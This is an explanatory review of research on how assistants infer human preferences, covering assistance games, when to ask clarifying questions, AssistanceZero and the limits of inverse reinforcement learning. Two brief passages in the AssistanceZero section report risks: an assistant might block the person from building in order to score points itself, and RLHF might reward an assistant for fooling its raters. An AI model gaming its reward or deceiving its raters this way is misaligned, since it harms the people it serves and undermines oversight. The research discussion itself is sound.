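How long a choice takes also depends on how careful the chooser is. If a careful guest's limits are twice as far away, she takes more than three times as long over a one-unit preference. An assistant that didn't know she was careful would wrongly conclude from her slowness that she was indifferent.

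### Sharing a burrito

People choose differently in company. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, asked what observers infer when two people eat together. Their model treats the pair as a single agent and adds a social cost to the usual reward and effort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much an action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Suppose γ is 1 and biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4. The discomfort is then 3.6 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, and 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. If the colleagues share the burrito anyway, they must really want it. If the couple don't share it, they probably aren't interested.

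In six experiments with 1,554 people, participants' judgments followed this pattern. When they knew a pair's relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence of desire if the relationship was more formal. When they had to infer the relationship, they took biting from the same burrito as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one if the pair badly wanted the food or the nearest knife was far away. A model that treated the shared bite as a direct cue to intimacy predicted the inference of closeness, but couldn't explain why its strength varied with desire for the food and distance to the knife. The full model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99. When the researchers fitted its weights on the food stories alone, it also predicted judgments about sharing towels, beds and secrets (r = 0.977).

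These correlations are between averages for each condition, which can hide people who reason differently, as many of the students did in the shock task. The researchers also revised the model after seeing data, to give more weight to alternatives relevant to the question. Because the model treats the pair as one agent, it cannot represent someone who shares reluctantly.

### Where people go wrong

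The best-documented mistake people make is assuming that others share their tastes. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, which Lucas and colleagues reanalyse, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at goldfish crackers, then asked a child for some. Only one of eight 14-month-olds gave her broccoli. The rest offered the crackers, which children generally prefer. Among 18-month-olds, 18 of 26 gave her broccoli.

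Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children may have been reasoning well from limited experience. A child who has mostly watched her own family, whose tastes resemble hers, has little reason to abandon the simple theory that everyone likes the same things. As she sees more disagreements, the theory that people have different tastes becomes more probable. Seeing more disagreements produced this shift in their simulations, but the results were closer to the children's behaviour when the simulated child started out 90% confident in the simple theory.

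Adults also project their own preferences onto others. Jern and colleagues cite a study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's views of political candidates influenced their estimates of what other voters thought, even when those voters had voted differently. Simulation theory, a long-standing account of theory of mind, would lead us to expect this. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes it as the view that people understand others by drawing on their own motivations and reasoning. One's own tastes are a reasonable first guess about a stranger's, but they cause errors if they still influence the guess after the stranger has shown that she wants something else.

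People can also read too much into details. In the candy task, a card with only one bag and a card with X in every bag are equally uninformative about X, but students ranked the one-bag card as weaker evidence. They may have noticed that the one-bag card involved no choice but missed that the choice on the other card was irrelevant.

The high correlations in this research measure how closely people's interpretations of choices match the model's, not how often people are right. Even with a correlation of 0.98, both could be wrong about a real person. The studies had no real preferences to check the answers against, because the candy choosers were hypothetical, Squirrel was a puppet and the student was a triangle on a screen.

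### Lessons for an assistant's designer

For designers, these experiments suggest that a log of what someone picked is hard to interpret unless it also includes what else was available, how much effort each option took and what the person knew at the time. Five red discs meant different things depending on what was in the box, so an assistant that stored only the five discs couldn't tell which meaning applied.

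However, designers can't assume that the options will be known. In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the full list, but Chen and colleagues point out that people usually have to work out the options for themselves. Someone who sees two friends share a burrito outside the laboratory, for example, has to realize that they could have bought two. Chen and colleagues had a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, propose the alternatives and score each one for reward, effort and risk before the inverse model did its calculation. This worked well for short stories about familiar situations, and the food stories all had American settings. It may work less well for a user whose options are unusual or whose customs the language model knows little about.

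The simple choice formula can also go wrong when options resemble each other. Suppose someone pours the guest's coffee into two pots and the assistant counts them as separate options. After seeing her choose tea once, the assistant would be 79% confident that she prefers tea, rather than 73%, although nothing about her or the drinks has changed. Jern and colleagues describe the classic version of this problem, with red and blue buses that are otherwise identical, and note that other choice formulas can avoid it.

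Adding up the utilities of separate items also causes problems, because the value of one item can depend on another. A disc player is worth little without a disc, and tomatoes don't improve ice cream. The amount of noise also depends on the choice. People may vary which candy they take, but hardly anyone offered $10 or $20 takes the $10, so an estimate of noise based on snack choices will be wrong for money. People also have false beliefs and plan badly, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman include these errors in their model of how people choose.

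The shock results are probably the most problematic for an assistant, because people often want help avoiding things, such as a long wait, a painful treatment or an embarrassing email. The experiments provide the least evidence about how people infer these preferences. To make an assistant interpret such choices well, a designer would have to test it with people who can say afterwards whether it got their preferences right.

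## How can a machine help someone while unsure what they want?

After seeing its guest take one cup of tea, the assistant is 73% confident that she prefers tea to coffee. It could bring her tea straight away or ask her first. It could also boil water, which both drinks need, and see whether she reaches for the teabags. To choose, it has to compare the benefit of learning more with the benefit of helping now.

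The main model for this problem is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both aim to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix two flaws in a simpler plan, where a robot infers someone's reward function by watching her (inverse reinforcement learning) and then adopts it. First, a robot that learned from her mornings that she wants coffee would start wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of getting her coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes she does the task as efficiently as she can while the robot watches, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. It would be better for her to show the robot where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to be able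 to ask what the steam button does.

### The parts of the game

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states, such as what is on the tray and whether the water is hot;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward parameter, θ, which stands for what the person wants, and a set of values it might have;
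- a reward function, R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ), which scores each step for both players at once;
- a prior, meaning the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ before play begins;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The person's teaching and the machine's learning don't have to be programmed in, because both raise the shared reward. The person also has no reason to mislead the machine, though this changes when the machine serves several people whose utilities differ.

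Planning for two agents with different information is usually extremely hard, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only difference is that the person knows θ and the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives each player a rule to follow. The person's rule lists what to do for each possible value of θ. The coordinator then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The machine can therefore play optimally knowing only the current state and the probability of each value of θ. For example, the assistant could forget its guest's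 individual visits and remember only the 73% probability.

The computation still grows quickly. If the person has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3^10, or 59,049, rules for the person at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor while still finding the optimal solution. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

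A coordinator is also unrealistic because nobody can program the person, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Later systems mostly use a fixed model of the person's behavior and search for the machine's best response to it. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the problem of finding this response is also a POMDP, according to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) in *AssistanceZero*.

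### Why a person might teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that doing a task well and teaching it well can require different actions. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

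Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignores the robot and makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of those values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

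Making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). If she considered only her own turn, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

They also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot watches someone steer it around a grid, then takes over from a random position. A simulated expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that square was. A simulated teacher passed through both high-reward areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher. It also did best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, meaning an intermediate value of b in the noisy-rational model. A robot that expects random behaviour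 learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfect behaviour, the teacher can't show it which reward function is hers, because many different ones predict the same perfect path.

No real people took part, so these results show only that teaching helps, not whether people do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach, which would violate the assumption of expert behaviour that many learning systems rely on.

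### When to ask

Asking is often the easiest way to learn what someone wants. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the time and bother of a question take away 0.1. If the guest always answers correctly, asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, however unsure the assistant was. Acting without asking is worth the probability the assistant gives to its best guess.

| Confidence that she prefers tea | Value of bringing tea now | Value of asking first | Better choice |
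|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Bring tea |

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected utility of the best action after hearing an answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now, before subtracting any utility lost by asking. Here it is 0.27 when the assistant is 73% confident, 0.12 at 88% and 0.05 at 95%. The assistant should ask whenever the value of information is more than 0.1.

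Whether the assistant should ask depends on the stakes and the reliability of the answer, as well as on its confidence. If the right drink were worth 10, perhaps because the guest is allergic to something in the other one, the assistant should keep asking until it is 99% sure. Now suppose the guest names the wrong drink one time in ten. At 73% confidence, her answer is still worth 0.17, so the assistant should ask. At 88%, it should bring tea without asking. Her answer would be worth only 0.02, because even if she said "coffee", the assistant would be just 55% confident that she preferred it.

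Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each one. The agent then subtracts the cost of asking from each question's expected gain. It asks the question with the largest result, or acts if no result is positive.

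The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test mixed games with different stakes: naming the right animal out of 100 was worth 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 was worth 10. The rival methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers tuned the number and the threshold for each task and cost. The new method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions.

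In one comparison on the mixed games, with a penalty of only 0.01 per question, the new method scored 14.14 and the best threshold method 11.49. Dong and colleagues also report gains of up to 1.36 points in high-penalty settings. The largest gain came from tests with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash at a penalty of 0.05 per question, where the method scored 5.01 and the best rival 3.65. With the same model, the method fell behind at higher penalties. It scored 1.38 against 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. An agent that asks too much when penalties are high is probably overestimating how much the answers will help. The language models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, and mistakes about diseases lost the most points. The researchers chose the penalties themselves and kept them the same for every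 question, which assumes that a tenth question annoys the user no more than the first.

### Learning first or learning while helping

A designer could avoid much of this planning by having the machine first learn the person's reward function and then do whatever scores best under it. The office-supplies example has this form, so it is a special case of the assistance game. In principle, separating learning from helping can't improve the result, because a machine that can mix the two can also do all its learning first.

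An assistant that only tries to learn as much as possible about someone's tastes can also waste questions. Suppose it is 73% confident about which drink a guest wants and has no idea whether she prefers ginger or lemon biscuits, but there are only ginger biscuits in the house. It would ask about biscuits, because that answer provides one bit of information, while the answer about the drink provides only 0.84 bits because the assistant already has a good guess. But only the answer about the drink can change what it brings her today. After accounting for the inconvenience of asking, the drink question gains 0.17 and the biscuit question loses 0.1. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues on this advantage of learning while helping, which is that the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

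The same issue affects how designers score questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, which should discourage the vague, safe questions that language models tend to ask. This usually picks out useful questions if every part of the goal affects the next action. Otherwise, it can favour a question whose answer wouldn't change what the assistant does next.

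Learning while helping also lets the assistant postpone a question that may prove unnecessary. If it boils the water and the guest picks up the teapot, it has learned her preference without asking and hasn't delayed her drink. A separate learning phase still makes sense when the person will be unavailable later, or when the machine will use the same knowledge many times. If the guest visited every week and the shop had both kinds of biscuit, the benefit of asking which kind she prefers could soon outweigh the trouble of asking.

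### Reading an instruction in context

Someone heading towards a door with her arms full can say "Can you hold that door?" without explaining which one. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses words and actions together. It assumes that the person has a goal, makes a plan for both of them, carries out her own part and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. In simplified form, it calculates:

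P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan for that goal) × P(words | plan for that goal)

The middle factor comes from the noisy-rational model. To estimate the last factor, the program turns parts of each plan into simple commands, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to phrase those commands as she did. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected burden on her, averaged over all the goals she might have.

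When the assistant infers what a person wants, it has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise it might treat its own inaction so far as part of the person's plan and conclude that she has a goal she doesn't need help with.

One set of tests used a puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and only one makes sense given where she is going. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and the assistant brings both. When she asks the assistant to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, so it can help without finding out which one she is after.

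Across 30 of these puzzles, the assistant gave the player's true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only her words and 0.31 when it used only her actions. A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles didn't contain enough information to identify the goal. The words-only and actions-only versions took 1.26 and 1.68 times as long to reach the goal. One hundred people who judged the same kind of puzzle averaged 0.67, and their judgments about the goal correlated with the assistant's at 0.93. In 25 household problems, the gap between the three versions was similar. The full version averaged 0.63, the words-only version 0.37 and the actions-only version 0.25. In one of these problems, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

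Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can interpret images, and it assigned the true goal a probability of only 0.29. GPT-4V saw only the final picture of each puzzle and is now several generations old, so the comparison provides little evidence about current models. The researchers designed the problems themselves, and the assistant's partner was a simulated player who mostly behaved as the program assumed.

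The program considers every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks but not for everything a real user might want. It also can't ask questions, and its method for choosing actions doesn't count learning more about the person's goal as a benefit. In the tea example, it would bring tea when 73% confident that the person wanted it.

### Learning from someone who is busy

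Robots that learn from people are usually designed as if the person had nothing to do but teach. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people who had their hands full assembling pizza while a robot passed them the ingredients. People could press a button to tell the robot that its last action was acceptable or unacceptable, but they didn't have to.

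The robot also learned from what people did with the pizza. Candon and colleagues divide the shared reward into one part for finishing the task, which the robot knows, and another for the person's preferences about how to do it. They assume the same preferences apply to both partners' actions. For example, someone who wants the peppers on first will reach for them herself and want the robot to bring them early. The robot can therefore treat each of her actions as something she chose over everything else she could have done at that point.

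Button presses go into the same noisy-rational formula. Approval means the robot's action was better than the alternatives, and disapproval means at least one alternative was better. Suppose the robot brings olives when it could have brought peppers or mushrooms, and b = 1. Its two hypotheses are that she values olives one unit more than each of the other two, or one unit less. If she approves, the odds that she likes olives rise by a factor of 3.7. If she disapproves, they fall only by half, because disapproval doesn't tell the robot which of the others she wanted.

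In simulations, the robot estimated a person's preferences better by combining her button presses with her actions. Candon and colleagues report only "a similar trend" with real users, so it isn't yet clear how much the method helps in practice. The method also assumes that the person wants the same things from the robot as from herself. It can't represent someone who spreads the sauce because she enjoys it and would rather the robot left it alone. The robot must also know in advance which features of the situation the person might care about, because it learns only how much weight she gives each one.

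### Building a house nobody has described

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds. In one, from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents collect objects, but only one knows which kind earns points. By the end of training, the other agent could work out the right kind from its partner's behaviour and collect nearly all the points itself.

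Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together but only the person can see the plan. Both place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space, with ten block types, counting air. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. But real houses have regular walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

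The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant practised with a simulated builder and learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared score also depended on the builder's moves, so it was hard to tell when the assistant had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra incentive to place correct ones, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

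Their method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires the score and the next position after each move, which an assistant doesn't have because both depend on the person. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next, and searches using those predictions. With the same simulated builder, it built 27% of the house on average and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so it had learned how to help and didn't need the extra computing time.

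They then compared it with two assistants based on how companies commonly train AI. One predicts what the builder will do next and does it when confident, like a code-completion tool. The other starts from the same network and learns to imitate recordings of an expert human helper. The table shows average results with a more realistic simulated builder.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
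|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

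The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, which could practise with a simulated builder for as long as the researchers liked, while the imitator had only nine recorded sessions with a human helper to learn from. The study also left out the most important alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants to give responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method can reward an assistant for fooling its raters and discourages it from asking questions, whereas in an assistance game the score depends on the person's real goal. They could score the assistant against the real goal because they had the plan of the house. For chatbots, they suggest having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed a written task, but they haven't tested this.

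### Which person is the machine practising with?

AssistanceZero never practised with a real person, so how well it worked depended on how realistic its simulated builder was. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight simulated builders, using recordings of five people over 18 sessions. Two learned to build purely by maximising the score and were unrealistically fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Others copied people's recorded moves. They predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes the best had finished only 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. The most realistic builders combined imitation with planning and had finished about 75% by then.

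The researchers then trained one assistant with each builder and tested it with all the other builders. The assistants trained with the two score-maximising builders did worst. One of those builders roughly follows the noisy-rational model, which the tea example also uses. That model may be good enough for a single choice between two drinks, but it poorly describes someone building a house over hundreds of steps.

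*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that an assistant can cause direct harm if its reward function, its model of what the person wants, is even slightly wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still finding out which options they liked. An assistant that treated their early choices as noisy signs of settled preferences could leave them worse off than if they had no help. For example, a guest who has never had coffee may choose it once to see what it is like. An assistant that takes this as her preference will keep bringing her coffee before she has had a chance to decide whether she likes it.

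## When does preference inference fail, and can an assistant do without it?

If an assistant wrongly infers that a guest likes coffee because she tried it once, she can correct the error by choosing tea on later visits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an error that no amount of further observation would correct. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which contains all her skill, habits and biases and turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and very different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour.

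Suppose the guest takes tea every time. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| How she chooses | What she values | What the assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the best option | Tea above coffee | Tea |
| She takes the worst option | Coffee above tea | Coffee |
| She takes tea whatever it is worth to her | Could be anything | No way to tell |

The noisy-rational formula has the same problem. Reversing the sign of b and of every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a coffee lover with b = −1 behaves exactly like a tea lover with b = 1. The designer of the assistant in the tea example excluded the coffee lover by assuming that b was positive.

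Asking the guest doesn't help, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. Someone who always does the worst thing for herself would also name the wrong drink. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, the explanations would still fit equally well. Other ambiguities are milder, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can settle most of those that matter.

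Without any assumption about the planner, an assistant can do little to protect the guest from its own ignorance. If each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her, the worst mistake loses her 2 units. An assistant that tosses a coin keeps her expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

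### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of the guest's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The strange explanations are close to this minimum because each adds only a line or two to that description, such as "she values whatever she does, and she does what she values most".

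A realistic explanation needs more detail. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods such as wine and chocolate after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. To explain one person's offer for the wine, an observer would have to work out how much of it reflected the wine and how much the irrelevant number, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate. Choosing the simplest explanation can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length.

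Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that realistic ones are longer. Their evidence is that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and with the order of the questions. The minus-sign result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about people's values or planning that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Another is that sincere regret about a choice is evidence that it was a mistake.

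Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will win.

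Most observers would wait to see how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong replies that such tests work only because observers already share assumptions about how people behave when they want love or money. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and suggests giving machines the assumptions that people use to interpret each other.

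A commenter objected that a machine would have to infer those assumptions from human behaviour too, and would face the same ambiguity. Armstrong agreed that this was no easier than inferring preferences. He proposes examining what happens inside the person's brain, because two Alices who play identically can reach their decisions differently, one by calculating the odds from the cards and the other by reading Bob's face. But neuroscientists can't yet extract this information from a brain, and someone would still have to decide which of the wishes represented there are Alice's own, since her brain also holds some idea of what Bob wants.

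No designer would assume that people always choose what they least want, so the theorem gives little reason to expect assistants to serve people the drinks they hate. It matters in practice because an assistant's assumptions about when people make mistakes have to come from its designers or its training. If those assumptions are wrong, more data about the user's choices won't necessarily reveal the error.

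### Allowing for temptation

A more realistic case is someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. An assistant could predict very well when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* handles such cases by building particular human weaknesses into its model of how people plan, then inferring a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together.

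Its model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient she is. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut has utility 4, a vegetarian meal has utility 6, and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. Four steps from the shop, the doughnut counts for 4/5, or 0.80, and the meal for 6/7, or 0.86, so a walker sets off for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnut counts for 2 and the meal for 1.5, so she goes into the shop. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this and takes the short route past the shop, while a "sophisticated" walker does and takes a longer route to avoid it.

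The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, against the observed path. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two trips and went the long way round to the vegetarian café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that assumed walkers were time-consistent inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

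Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is good evidence that people don't simply count choices, but weaker evidence that they reason as the program does. In another experiment, 120 people had seen the walker choose the café before and knew that she had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it.

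The researchers could compare the program only with human judgment, and they call finding a better standard a priority. The program can also recognise only the weaknesses on its list. If the walker took a longer route to avoid a former colleague, the program would have to attribute her choice to caution about doughnuts, a false belief, a taste for some other restaurant, or noise.

### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

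No list of human weaknesses will be complete, so an assistant needs to know how much damage an error in its model of a person does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people who had known reward functions. They changed one part of the planning calculation at a time to make these people short-sighted, optimistic, overconfident about controlling chance, or especially averse to losses. A robot then tried to infer their reward functions.

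When the robot wrongly treated a biased person as noisy-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a bigger one further away. The robot assumes she compared the two and infers that the bigger reward can't be worth much more to her.

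In many cases, the robot needed to know only the kind of bias, and could be wrong about its strength. Bias could even make people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they wanted to go fast. There were four possible reward functions, so blind guessing would give an error score of 1.39 (lower is better). Watching the far-sighted drivers reduced the score only to 1.38, while watching the short-sighted ones reduced it to 0.69.

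Ordinary noise in a person's choices can be informative for a similar reason. If a guest always chooses tea, the robot learns only that she prefers it, but if she sometimes takes coffee by mistake, the robot can estimate roughly how much she prefers tea from how often that happens. To do this, the robot needs an accurate model of her errors.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of behaviour in which actions can vary continuously, they construct a hypothetical person who differs as little as they like from the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. This person has to be strange, though, because she is especially likely to take exactly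 the actions in the record but not almost identical ones.

For better-behaved people, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. A larger c gives a tighter guarantee. The assumption often seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

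The researchers also recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad whose position the learner had to infer. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. This would mislead a learner that assumed the pilots were skilled. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers made its model more like the real pilots, and there was no sign that a small error in the model ruined the estimate. But they had trained a single program to imitate all ten people and treated it as the true pilot, so the test gives little evidence about how individuals differ.

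Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the inferred reward. Suppose one reward function gives tea 0.01 and coffee 0, and another gives tea 0 and coffee 0.01. They are numerically close but express opposite preferences. Rewards of 1 and 0 for tea and coffee are numerically far from rewards of 100 and 0, but express the same preference. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. By this measure, they find that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

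The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the average error for people who satisfy an extra condition, while Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee more generally. Better models of people should therefore usually help, but an assistant can't be sure that its remaining errors are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses doubt that anyone will remove these errors completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

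Some mistakes about which options a person had are much worse than others. In the most extreme case examined in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot has a wrong list of the person's options, and its estimate of what she wants shifts strongly towards the opposite. The paper suggests that designers may be able to limit the harm by deliberately erring towards the safer kinds of mistake.

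### Values that behaviour never shows

Even a perfect model of how people choose can't be used to infer values from choices they have never made. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. People care about many outcomes like this, including disasters and technologies that don't exist yet. Predicting these values from the few that people do reveal is a task he calls the value generalisation problem.

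Statistics can help when many people have faced similar choices. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard because it has data on what people with similar tastes enjoy. There is little such data for a very personal situation, and none for one that has never happened to anyone.

De Font-Reaulx's answer is that people want most things because those things lead to something else they want, so an observer can infer some values from others. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated, but she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. For this case, his formula comes to:

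value of being vaccinated = its value for its own sake + (fall in the risk of flu) × (how much worse flu is than no flu)

The value of the vaccine to Miriam depends on what she believes the risks are. If flu would lower her utility by 100 units, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6 units to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

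De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to capture what people value but not why, because a utility function specifies only how much someone values an outcome. An assistant that recorded only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" might book her a second appointment the next day. If it understood why she got vaccinated, it could predict that she would also avoid a colleague with flu. De Font-Reaulx also thinks an assistant could easily infer that people don't want catastrophes, since a catastrophe would ruin almost everything they care about.

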